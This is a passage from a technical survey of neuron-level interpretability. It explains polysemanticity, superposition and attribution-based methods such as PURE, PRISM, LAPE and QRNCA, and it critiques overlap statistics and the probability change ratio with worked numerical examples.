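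Ait Hou and Hwa also replaced the activations of selected GPT-2 neurons with their averages. For 53 words, they labelled two meanings A and B and measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each meaning:

| Neurons replaced | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active for both meanings alike | −0.07 | +0.17 |
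| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for meaning B had a clear and selective effect. The effect of the neurons for meaning A is harder to trust, because random neurons changed perplexity by a similar amount in the other direction. Neurons active for both meanings hardly affected either, so they would not meet the causal condition of Barez and colleagues. However, correcting for word form removed the label "polysemantic" from only about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that had it. Ait Hou and Hwa consider the estimate conservative, but it leaves most of these neurons unexplained.

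### The superposition argument

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that some neurons have unrelated meanings because the network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's floppy ear. The paper assumes that each feature has a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons, and that the layer adds these patterns together in proportion to how strongly each feature is present. Superposition is the use of overlapping directions to represent more features than neurons. The argument for superposition has three premises.

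The number of useful features must exceed the number of neurons. A layer with $m$ neurons can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. To represent more features, the network has to let some directions overlap, so when one feature is active, those that overlap with it appear slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Interference can be small in a large layer, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

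Features must also rarely be active together. Most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example, so a feature for him would rarely be active. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, both are active on only 1 token in 10,000, so they seldom interfere with each other.

Finally, a nonlinear function must suppress the interference that remains when a single feature is active. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes all negative interference. Adding a negative constant, called a bias, before applying ReLU can also remove small positive interference.

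If all three premises hold, the network can reduce its loss by representing extra features, and individual neurons will respond to several of them.

### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how this works. Give three features the directions

$$w_1=(1,\;0),\qquad w_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad w_3=(-0.5,\;-0.87),$$

which are 120° apart. Let each feature $f_i$ be 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The activations of the two neurons are $h=f_1w_1+f_2w_2+f_3w_3$, and the next layer estimates each feature as $\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h)$.

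| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Estimates before ReLU | Estimates after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, it causes interference of −0.5 in each of the other two estimates. ReLU removes this interference, so all three estimates are exactly right. When two features are present, each of their estimates is half of what it should be. When all three are present, the activations cancel out, so the next layer cannot distinguish this case from an input with no features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to show that no read-out, however complex, could recover the features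 in this last case.

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two. Rotating the directions would still leave each neuron responding to at least two features, because when the directions are 120° apart, at most one feature can have no effect on a given neuron.

Whether this arrangement pays off depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each is present independently with probability $p$. The total squared error is 0.5 when exactly two are present and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is

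$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5+p^3\times 3=1.5p^2+1.5p^3 .$$

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always guess $p$ for the third, which has an expected error of $p(1-p)$. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the expected error is about 0.004 with superposition and 0.048 without it. When $p$ is above $\tfrac13$, dropping a feature gives the lower error.

The example also shows why the nonlinearity is essential. Without ReLU, the expected error for the three overlapping features is $1.5p+1.5p^2$, or 0.079 at $p=0.05$, which is worse than dropping one feature. A bound that Shi and colleagues derive implies that no linear read-out could have an expected error below $p(1-p)$ here.

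Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind on artificial data, using two hidden units and five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

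They explain these choices by splitting the loss into two parts. For inputs with exactly one feature, at full strength, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_j)^2 ,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $b_i$ is its bias. The first sum is the cost of representing features poorly, and the second is the cost of interference. In the three-feature example, every $w_i\cdot w_j$ is −0.5 and the biases are zero, so both sums are zero.

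The toy networks also arranged features according to which ones occurred together. Features that never co-occur tended to point in opposite directions. Features that often co-occur were at right angles if there was room, and otherwise sometimes merged into one. If language models do the same, the concepts that share a neuron through superposition will often come from quite different texts. A researcher who compares the capital of Ireland only with other capitals would then miss those concepts.

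### Doubts about superposition as the explanation

Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Researchers have since questioned both the inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition and some of the premises.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features with the directions $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. The layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, but the features are not aligned with the neurons. An MLP's nonlinear function makes this alignment more likely but does not guarantee it. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by how much the directions overlap and whether the features can be recovered, not by how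 neurons respond.

The assumption that every feature has a single direction is also in doubt. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. If they are right, other features could still be in superposition, but the number of directions would be a poor measure of the number of concepts.

Another difficulty is that the three-feature network only stores features and reads them back, while MLP neurons also compute new ones. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values with shared neurons, but Shi and colleagues recount mixed results from later experiments. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, which seemed to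 show computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task accidentally mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing. When they trained with squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. With the same numbers of features and neurons, the choice of loss determined whether features shared neurons. Language models train with neither loss, so the experiment does not show which solution they learn.

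*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise treats superposition as only one of several causes of polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. They also cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the texts that most strongly activated random directions had a coherent theme about as often as the top texts for real neurons. A convincing set of labels for a neuron is therefore weak evidence about how the network represents concepts.

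### Polysemanticity from initialisation

Neurons can become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trace this to the random weights at the start of training. One neuron may start out as the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Training strengthens each feature's best match. If there is also pressure to keep few neurons active, each feature ends up on a single neuron, which may be the same one for both.

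With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting out on the same neuron. Since there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m} .$$

With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about 8 pairs of features are expected to collide on the same neuron, even though there are 16 neurons for every feature. In about half of these collisions, the two features have weights of the same sign, so they interfere and training separates them. In the rest, one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative. ReLU then removes the interference in the output, so both features can stay on the neuron. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons was close to this estimate.

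The toy model never activates two features at once, so this kind of collision does not increase its loss. If dogs and aeroplanes often appeared together, their effects on the neuron would partly cancel, and training would tend to separate them. The mechanism is therefore most plausible for concepts that rarely occur in the same text. In a gated network, the plus or minus sign that Arora and colleagues attach to each neuron's number would already separate the two uses.

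*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) also found that toy networks that began training with negative biases developed neurons about as monosemantic as those of the best network trained with a penalty on activations, with comparable loss. A network can therefore have more polysemantic neurons than its task requires. Switching off a polysemantic neuron to remove one concept damages the others it responds to, whatever caused the overlap, but the remedy depends on the cause. Adding neurons relieves a shortage of room, but it only makes collisions rarer.

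### What attribution adds

The gradient depends on the input, so attribution can distinguish two uses of a neuron even when its activation is the same in both. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on both a text about Ireland and a text about music. One later unit promotes "Dublin" and has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+s)$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $s$ is 0 on text about Ireland and −5 elsewhere. Another later unit promotes "piano" and has the same form, except that its $s$ is 0 on text about music and −5 elsewhere.

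| | Score for "Dublin" | Score for "piano" |
|---|---|---|
| Text about Ireland | 2 | 0 |
| Text about music | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The neuron's activation is 2 on both texts, so activation alone does not distinguish its two uses. Gradient × activation distinguishes them because the slope is 1 for the unit that is active on each text and 0 for the other, which gives scores of 2 and 0. Averaging over the two texts loses this distinction, since both averages are 1, the same as for a neuron that promoted both words a little on every text.

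Measuring the effect of ablation on each text separately would also reveal the neuron's two uses, but zeroing the neuron throughout the model removes both.

The distinction disappears if everything after the neuron is linear, because the gradient is then the same on all inputs. Another approach is to look at what drives the neuron. If $b_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the layer below, its contribution to the neuron's activation $a$ is

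$$R_j=b_j\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial b_j} .$$

This is gradient × activation again, with the neuron itself as the output. Two inputs can produce the same $a$ through quite different sets of contributions.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues use these contributions in *PURE* to split one neuron into several "virtual" neurons. They studied the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated the contributions of all units in the layer below. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the images into two groups, so that images in the same group had similar contributions. A new image belongs to the group whose average contributions are closest to its own.

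PURE split one neuron's images into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. To check the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, to measure how similar the crops were. In ResNet-101, PURE's groups were more distinct than those from clustering the activations of the neuron's whole layer, and almost as distinct as those from DINOv2, an image model applied directly to the crops. The same trend held for three, four and five groups.

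Activations did worse because they reflect everything in the picture. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and two pictures with similar vegetation could produce very different activations if one also contained an aeroplane or a boat. The contributions to this neuron depend much less on unrelated objects.

PURE leaves the researcher to decide whether a neuron is polysemantic. With the number of groups set to two, it would also split a neuron for dogs, perhaps into two breeds, and the researcher would have to notice that the groups look alike. Dreyer and colleagues measure how different the groups are by taking the average CLIP distance between groups and subtracting the average distance within them. The result should be smaller for two dog breeds than for lipsticks and boars. It still depends on how CLIP represents similarity, and they name tests with human judges as future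 work.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) explicitly tested the dog-breed case in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They looked for channels in ResNet-50 that matter for at least two classes, meaning that the channel provides more than 3% of the total attribution for each class on at least 75% of that class's training images. For each class, they then averaged the contributions of the lower-layer channels and compared the averages by cosine similarity.

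If the channel detects something that two dog breeds have in common, the same lower-layer channels should drive it for both, so the similarity should be high. Hesse and colleagues call a channel polysemantic only if the similarity is below 0.5. Channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a similarity of 0.47. Almost all pairs of classes below the threshold were also far apart in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. This supports the test but is not an independent check, because they used the same comparison to choose the threshold.

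The test can still be wrong in both directions. A channel for vehicles in general might respond to wheels on cars and hulls on boats, so its inputs would differ even though it has one broad meaning. Conversely, two unrelated objects with similar textures might activate the same lower-layer channels.

Hesse and colleagues then rebuilt the network so that each concept has its own channel. Let $A$ be the input from lower-layer channels that mainly serve concept 1, $B$ the input from those that mainly serve concept 2, and $C$ the rest. The new channels receive $A+C$ and $B+C$. Because this counts $C$ twice, a residual channel subtracts it once:

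$$(A+C)+(B+C)-C=A+B+C .$$

The sum restores the original channel, so the network's predictions do not change. Hesse and colleagues tested all the channels that they had classed as polysemantic, using images they had not used for the split. These are the average activations as percentages of the original channel's:

| Images | New channel for concept 1 | New channel for concept 2 | Residual channel |
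|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

These figures show that each new channel fires for its own concept and hardly at all for the other, but not whether switching off one new channel would affect predictions for the other class, or how the new channels respond to the remaining ImageNet classes. The method handles two concepts at a time and requires class labels, so anyone applying it to a language model would first have to choose which concepts to compare.

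### Several descriptions for one neuron

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron five descriptions without splitting it into parts. For each neuron, PRISM collects 1,000 web texts from the 1% with the highest average activation. A separate language model turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means sorts the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 texts in each group that activate the neuron most, with the most activating words marked, and writes a short description of the group.

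The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, so a lower score means the neuron is more polysemantic. A neuron for dogs might receive five descriptions of different breeds, in which case PRISM would split it, as PURE does. But the descriptions are close in meaning, so the score would be high and the neuron would count as monosemantic.

A neuron with a general function is harder for PRISM to describe, because PRISM groups texts by overall meaning. Texts that activate a comma neuron, for example, might fall into groups about law, cooking and sport. The marked words in the texts may lead Gemini to describe the commas, but if it describes the subjects instead, the neuron will look polysemantic.

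Kopf and colleagues compared the scores with ratings from seven participants on eight examples, and the two mostly agreed. One GPT-2 XL neuron received 0.40 from a human and 0.38 from PRISM. To test whether the descriptions were also accurate, they had a language model write ten texts to match each description, then used AUROC to measure how well the neuron's activation separated these from 1,000 random texts.

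| AUROC | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Best method with one description | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Taking the best of five descriptions raises the score by chance alone. If all five were useless and the ten texts were independent, the best would still score about 0.61 on average. The results of 0.85 and 0.71 are higher than that, so PRISM usually finds at least one description that fits. But all five descriptions of a truly polysemantic neuron should fit, and in Llama the average is close to the chance level of 0.5. Many of the apparent meanings of Llama's neurons may therefore come from the clustering or labelling rather than the neurons.

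When Kopf and colleagues increased the number of groups, the best description improved but the average one got worse, because the clustering split up coherent patterns. PRISM uses only activations, so its descriptions cover when a neuron fires, not what it contributes to the output. Grouping the texts by attribution scores instead would show whether the five descriptions correspond to different uses of the neuron.

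## Comparing a neuron's scores across concepts

PURE and PRISM start from one neuron and look for its different uses. To find neurons for a particular concept, researchers can instead score every neuron for several concepts and look for those that score high for the target and low for the others. They can then measure specificity from the ranking before they switch any neurons off.

### Overlap and its chance level

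The simplest comparison is between lists. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the sets of top-ranked neurons for concepts A and B, their overlap is the share of one set that also belongs to the other. Jaccard similarity divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|N_A\cap N_B|}{|N_A|},\qquad J=\frac{|N_A\cap N_B|}{|N_A\cup N_B|}.$$

Both measures depend on the size of the sets. Suppose each set is a random selection containing a fraction $p$ of all neurons. A neuron in one set then has a probability $p$ of being in the other, so the expected overlap is $p$. A fraction $p^2$ of all neurons is in both sets and $2p-p^2$ is in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is about $p^2/(2p-p^2)=p/(2-p)$.

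| Share of all neurons in each set | Overlap by chance | Jaccard similarity by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.18 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |

An overlap of 30% would be remarkable if each set contained 1% of the neurons, but unrelated sets that each contain 30% should overlap that much by chance. The overlap of more than 60% between neurons for positive and negative film reviews also means little without the size of the sets.

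In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) compared the 40% most active neurons for question answering, translation and summarisation. They found an overlap of 24–26% between tasks and concluded that each task uses its own specialised neurons. If this figure is the share of one task's set that is also in another's, it is well below the 40% expected by chance. If it is Jaccard similarity, it is almost exactly the chance level. Elsewhere, Kabakibo and colleagues report an overlap of 68–72% between the top 40% for the same kinds of task, which is above chance on either reading and hard to reconcile with the lower figure.

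Random sets are also too easy a standard if some neurons score highly for nearly every concept, because lists for unrelated concepts will overlap more than random sets do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing overlap within domains to overlap between them. For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons with positive attribution scores. They subtracted the average overlap between tasks from different domains from the average overlap between tasks in the same domain, then repeated the calculation 10,000 times with shuffled domain labels. A neuron on every list adds the same amount to both averages, so it doesn't affect the difference.

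Set difference selects neurons by comparing the lists of top-scoring neurons for each concept. The strict version keeps only neurons that are on the target concept's list and no other. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) takes the top 1% of neurons for each of four image-and-text tasks and sorts them into 15 groups according to which lists they appear on. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses a milder rule that removes only neurons in the top 0.5% for all seven of its tasks, so a neuron on six of the lists still counts as task-specific. Both rules depend on the cut-off, because a neuron on concept A's list that just misses concept B's counts as exclusive to A even if it contributes almost as much to B.

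### Scores for three concepts

Comparing the scores themselves avoids this loss of information. Take four neurons with the following scores for concepts A, B and C, where A is the target:

| Neuron | A | B | C | A's share of the total | Entropy | A minus highest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0 |
| n2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 5 |
| n3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1 |
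| n4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.45 | −4 |

Neuron n1 has the highest raw score for A, although it contributes about equally to all three concepts. The target's share is a neuron's score for A divided by the sum of its scores for all concepts. Ranking by this share puts n2 first and n1 third. The share is Knauer and Rodner's measure, computed from attribution instead of association.

The share doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes. A neuron with scores of 0.01, 0 and 0 has a share of 1 but contributes almost nothing, so researchers also need a minimum score. Negative scores can make the share meaningless. Scores of 6, −5 and 0 add up to 1, which gives a share of 6. Counting only positive scores would make this neuron look perfectly specific to A, even though switching it off would also change the output for B. Computing the share from absolute values avoids this mistake.

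A contrastive output, such as a logit difference, builds the comparison into the attribution, because a neuron's gradient × activation score for the difference is its score for one logit minus its score for the other. If the columns of the table were three possible answers to one prompt, contrasting A with C would give n2 a score of 6 and n3 a score of 5. Contrasting A with B would give n2 a score of 5 and n3 a score of 1, the same as n1. But comparing concepts usually means comparing scores from different prompts, and a contrastive output only compares answers to the same prompt.

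### Putting the scores on one scale

Scores from different prompts may not be comparable. For example, when the output is a probability, every neuron's score shrinks as the model becomes nearly certain of the answer. If every score for B were ten times larger for a reason like this, n2's scores would be 6, 10 and 0. Its share for A would fall from 0.86 to 0.38, but its rank among the neurons for B would not change.

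One remedy is to divide each score by the total for its concept. The four neurons' scores add up to 21 for A, 13 for B and 14 for C. After this normalisation, n2 still has the highest share for A, at 0.79. But n3 contributes 24% of the total for A and 31% of the total for B, so it is now more specific to B than to A.

Both results are valid. The raw scores are appropriate if they estimate effects in the same unit and the researcher wants to know where switching off the neuron would do the most damage. The normalised scores show the neuron's share of each concept's total score, but normalisation can magnify noise. If the model has no information about C, all the scores for C may be close to zero, and dividing by their total makes meaningless differences look large.

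### Entropy and the nearest competitor

Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's scores are spread over concepts, without choosing a target. If $q_c$ is the share of concept $c$ in the neuron's total, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c q_c\log q_c .$$

The entropy is 0 when one concept accounts for the whole total and $\log k$ when $k$ concepts contribute equally. In the table, n1 is close to the maximum of $\log 3\approx1.10$. The values for n2 and n4 are similar because each neuron favours one concept, but n4 favours C. A researcher therefore needs a second step to find which concept each low-entropy neuron favours.

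*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure as LAPE, the method whose English and Vietnamese neurons had so little effect in Le and Li's tests. LAPE calculates the shares from firing frequencies instead of attribution scores. Tang and colleagues recorded these frequencies on 100 million tokens per language and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then assigned each neuron to every language in which it fired often enough, which for Llama 2 70B meant on more than 51.5% of tokens. A neuron that fired once in a million tokens, always in French, would have an entropy of 0, so without such a threshold it could be selected as a French neuron.

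*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a low-entropy neuron can still be active for more than one language. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in Llama 2 70B, but the lists for the seven languages have 34,527 entries, so the average "specific" neuron is on 1.5 lists. About 25% of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were the same, possibly because the two languages share some characters.

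Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a stricter score called ConAct, the difference between how often a neuron fires for its top culture and how often it fires for the runner-up. Each neuron is assigned only to its top culture, and a neuron that fires equally often for its top two cultures scores 0. They compared ConAct with LAPE and with the distance from the neuron's average firing frequency. With each score, they selected 1% of the neurons for each of 25 cultures, set them to zero, and tested three models on questions about pictures. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

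| Score used to select neurons | Qwen2.5-VL: own culture / others | Pangea: own culture / others | LLaVA: own culture / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (LAPE) | +0.6 / +0.6 | −0.7 / −0.4 | −4.4 / −4.4 |
| Distance from average | −4.6 / −1.3 | −4.2 / −1.3 | −1.5 / −0.5 |
| Margin over runner-up (ConAct) | −5.5 / −0.6 | −4.3 / −0.7 | −1.4 / −0.6 |

In Qwen and Pangea, the margin roughly halved the damage to other cultures without reducing the effect on the target. In LLaVA, it had no advantage over the distance from average. The neurons LAPE selected in LLaVA lowered accuracy the most, but by the same amount for every culture. This may be partly because Zhao and colleagues first formed a pool of low-entropy neurons and then chose those that fired most often for the culture, which favours generally active neurons within the pool.

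### How QRNCA discounts shared neurons

*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) applies the comparison to attribution scores. Its method, QRNCA (Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution), extends the knowledge-neuron procedure to models like Llama and to answers longer than one token. Chen et al. tested it mainly on Llama 2 7B, using 552 exam questions from six school subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages.

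They first make each question multiple-choice, so that the output is a single letter however long the answer is. The wrong options are answers to other questions from the same field. They put each question in three prompt templates and shuffle the options so that the correct answer is not tied to one letter.

They then calculate integrated gradients in 16 steps for one of the two factors that a gated MLP multiplies together. Scaling this factor scales the neuron's activation in proportion, so the score is the same as for the activation. They add up each neuron's scores over the three templates and divide by the total for all neurons. The neurons that pass the same 0.2 cut-off that Dai and colleagues use form the question's cluster.

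The comparison between questions comes next. Inverse cluster attribution gives neuron $i$ the weight

$$\mathrm{ica}_i=\log\frac{\text{number of clusters}}{(\text{number of clusters that contain } i)+1},$$

and the neuron's final score is its attribution multiplied by this weight. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) likens the step to TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to give less weight to words found in many documents.

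To apply it to the four neurons above, let each concept have one cluster, consisting of the neurons that score at least 4:

| Neuron | Clusters containing it | Weight | Attribution for A | Final score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 3 | log(3/4) ≈ −0.29 | 9 | −2.6 |
| n2 | 1 | log(3/2) ≈ 0.41 | 6 | 2.4 |
| n3 | 2 | log(3/3) = 0 | 5 | 0 |

Neuron n4 is not in A's cluster, so it is not a candidate. The neuron with the highest raw score now has the lowest final score, and n3's score falls to zero because it is also in B's cluster.

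The penalty is this harsh because there are only three clusters. With 552, a neuron in one cluster has a weight of 5.6 and a neuron in two has 5.2, only 7% less. Even a neuron in 100 clusters has a weight of 1.7, so it can still outrank a neuron found in only one if its attribution is more than 3.3 times as high. This helps explain why Chen, Dejl and Toni also need a hard limit. They keep the 20 neurons with the highest final scores and remove any that appear in more than 30% of clusters. The removed "common neurons" promote punctuation, frequent words and option letters, such as "B" for neuron 7670 in layer 31. On average, 12.9 neurons remain for each subject question and 15.2 for each language question.

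The weight depends on how many questions have the neuron in their clusters, regardless of which concepts those questions belong to. A neuron in the clusters of all 100 biology questions and no others gets the same weight as one in 100 clusters spread over all six subjects, although only the first is an excellent candidate for a biology neuron. QRNCA therefore favours neurons specific to single questions, even when the researcher wants neurons specific to a whole subject. A researcher looking for biology neurons could count the subjects in which a neuron appears instead of the questions.

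### The probability change ratio

To test their neurons, Chen, Dejl and Toni doubled the activations (boosting) or set them to zero (suppressing) and recorded the percentage change in the probability of the correct answer. They did this for the questions themselves and for random questions from other fields. The probability change ratio is

$$\mathrm{PCR}=\frac{|\text{average change on related questions}|}{|\text{average change on unrelated questions}|}.$$

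A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect both groups equally.

| Neurons | Subjects, boost | Subjects, suppress | Languages, boost | Languages, suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Most active | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge neurons, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| QRNCA without inverse weighting | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA without removing common neurons | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
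| Full QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

The adapted knowledge neurons were clearly important but not specific. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024), the extended version of the paper, reports that zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by 86% on the questions used to find them and by 85% on questions from other subjects. They were probably neurons for answering multiple-choice questions. The ratio between the two effects improves with both inverse weighting and the removal of common neurons, so comparing scores across questions helps.

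However, a ratio can be large because its numerator is large or because its denominator is small. The random neurons have a ratio of 2.0 for boosting languages, but the changes behind it are +0.08% and +0.04%, so they had practically no effect on anything. The extended version also gives the changes for the other methods:

| Test | QRNCA without inverse weighting: related / unrelated | Full QRNCA: related / unrelated |
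|---|---|---|
| Subjects, boost | +2,404% / +983% | +77% / +18% |
| Subjects, suppress | −83% / −74% | −28% / −5% |
| Languages, boost | +1,225% / +190% | +249% / +7% |
| Languages, suppress | −82% / −37% | −56% / +1.6% |

The ratio of 36.0 for suppressing languages comes from dividing the 56.20% change in the target language by the unrelated change of 1.56%. If the unrelated change had been 0.5%, the ratio would have been 112, although nobody would notice the difference in the model's behaviour. The changes for boosting languages, 248.64% and 6.91%, also give a ratio of 36.0, not the published 41.2.

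The ratio does not show how much weaker the neurons' effect on their own questions has become. For subjects, suppressing the neurons from the full method lowers the probability of the correct answer by only 28%, compared with 83% without inverse weighting. Much of this difference comes from removing common neurons. That step removes only about seven of up to 20 neurons per question, but it reduces the effect of suppression from 59% to 28% and the effect of boosting from +919% to +77%.

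Averages of percentage changes can mislead in other ways. A probability that starts at 50% can rise by at most 100%, so an average rise of 2,404% must come largely from questions where the model initially gave the right answer a very low probability. Positive and negative changes can also cancel, as attribution scores can. If they cancelled completely on the unrelated questions, the ratio would be infinite. Reporting the average absolute change for each group would prevent this cancellation and show whether a high ratio reflects a strong effect on the target or just a weak one on everything else.

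### Near and far competitors

The main weakness of all these scores is that they depend on which concepts the researcher chooses to compare. If the researcher leaves out concept B, n3's share for A rises from 0.56 to 1, the same as n2's, even though the model hasn't changed.

Far competitors, which have little in common with the target, reveal neurons with a general function. For example, a question about photosynthesis shows whether a neuron for Ireland's capital also matters for answering questions in general. Testing whether the neuron is about capitals in general requires a near competitor, which shares something with the target, such as France's capital.

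The probability change ratio uses only far competitors (unrelated questions from other fields), so it can't show whether neurons found for one biology question affect every other biology question just as much. Overlaps between the neuron lists suggest that some fields are nearer to each other than others. In QRNCA, the neurons for biology and geography had an overlap of 0.49, compared with 0.35 for mathematics and geography. Overlaps between languages were only 0.02 to 0.13, with Chinese and Japanese near the top at 0.12. Chen, Dejl and Toni take the higher overlap between subjects as a sign of polysemantic neurons, but the subject questions are all English exam questions, so neurons for that kind of text could also raise the overlap.

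Other studies also find that related concepts are the hardest to separate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the sets of important neurons for different tasks and found a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.19, except between two tasks from the same collection of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to English and 11 programming languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons usually harmed that language more than the others, but the difference was smaller for C# and Java. These are also the languages whose programs the model represents most similarly to equivalent programs in other languages. Java's neurons might have looked much more specific if the study had compared Java only with English and French.

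The nearest competitor isn't always the concept closest in meaning. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) adapted LAPE to a model that processes sound. Anger and happiness shared more neurons than most pairs of emotions, perhaps because both involve excited speech. When Kawamura and colleagues compared two collections of recordings, the neurons for coughs in one overlapped more with the neurons for dogs in the other than with its neurons for coughs. The neurons for trains overlapped with those for wind, which may be audible in the background of train recordings. It is therefore safer to start with many competitors and measure which ones are near.

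The result can also change when the target stays the same but the competing examples change. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured how often labelled units in an image network fire on images without the labelled object. A pair of units for buildings fired on 43% of the Google images without buildings, but only 11% of those from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. For pedestrian crossings, the difference went the other way when Dalal and colleagues counted only activations above 40% of the maximum, with 1.5% of the Google images and 9.8% of the ADE20K images exceeding that threshold. This may be because ADE20K contains more street scenes that resemble a crossing.

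Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, combine several kinds of competitor. They score units in MLP and attention layers by gradient × activation on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. To remove units for the task format, they subtract the score on a version that contains only the answer options and instructions. To remove units that respond to a country's name, they exclude the top 1% on reading exercises where the answer is a country mentioned in the text. Finally, they compare the countries with each other. If $s_c$ is a unit's score for country $c$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores over all 16, they keep the unit for that country only if

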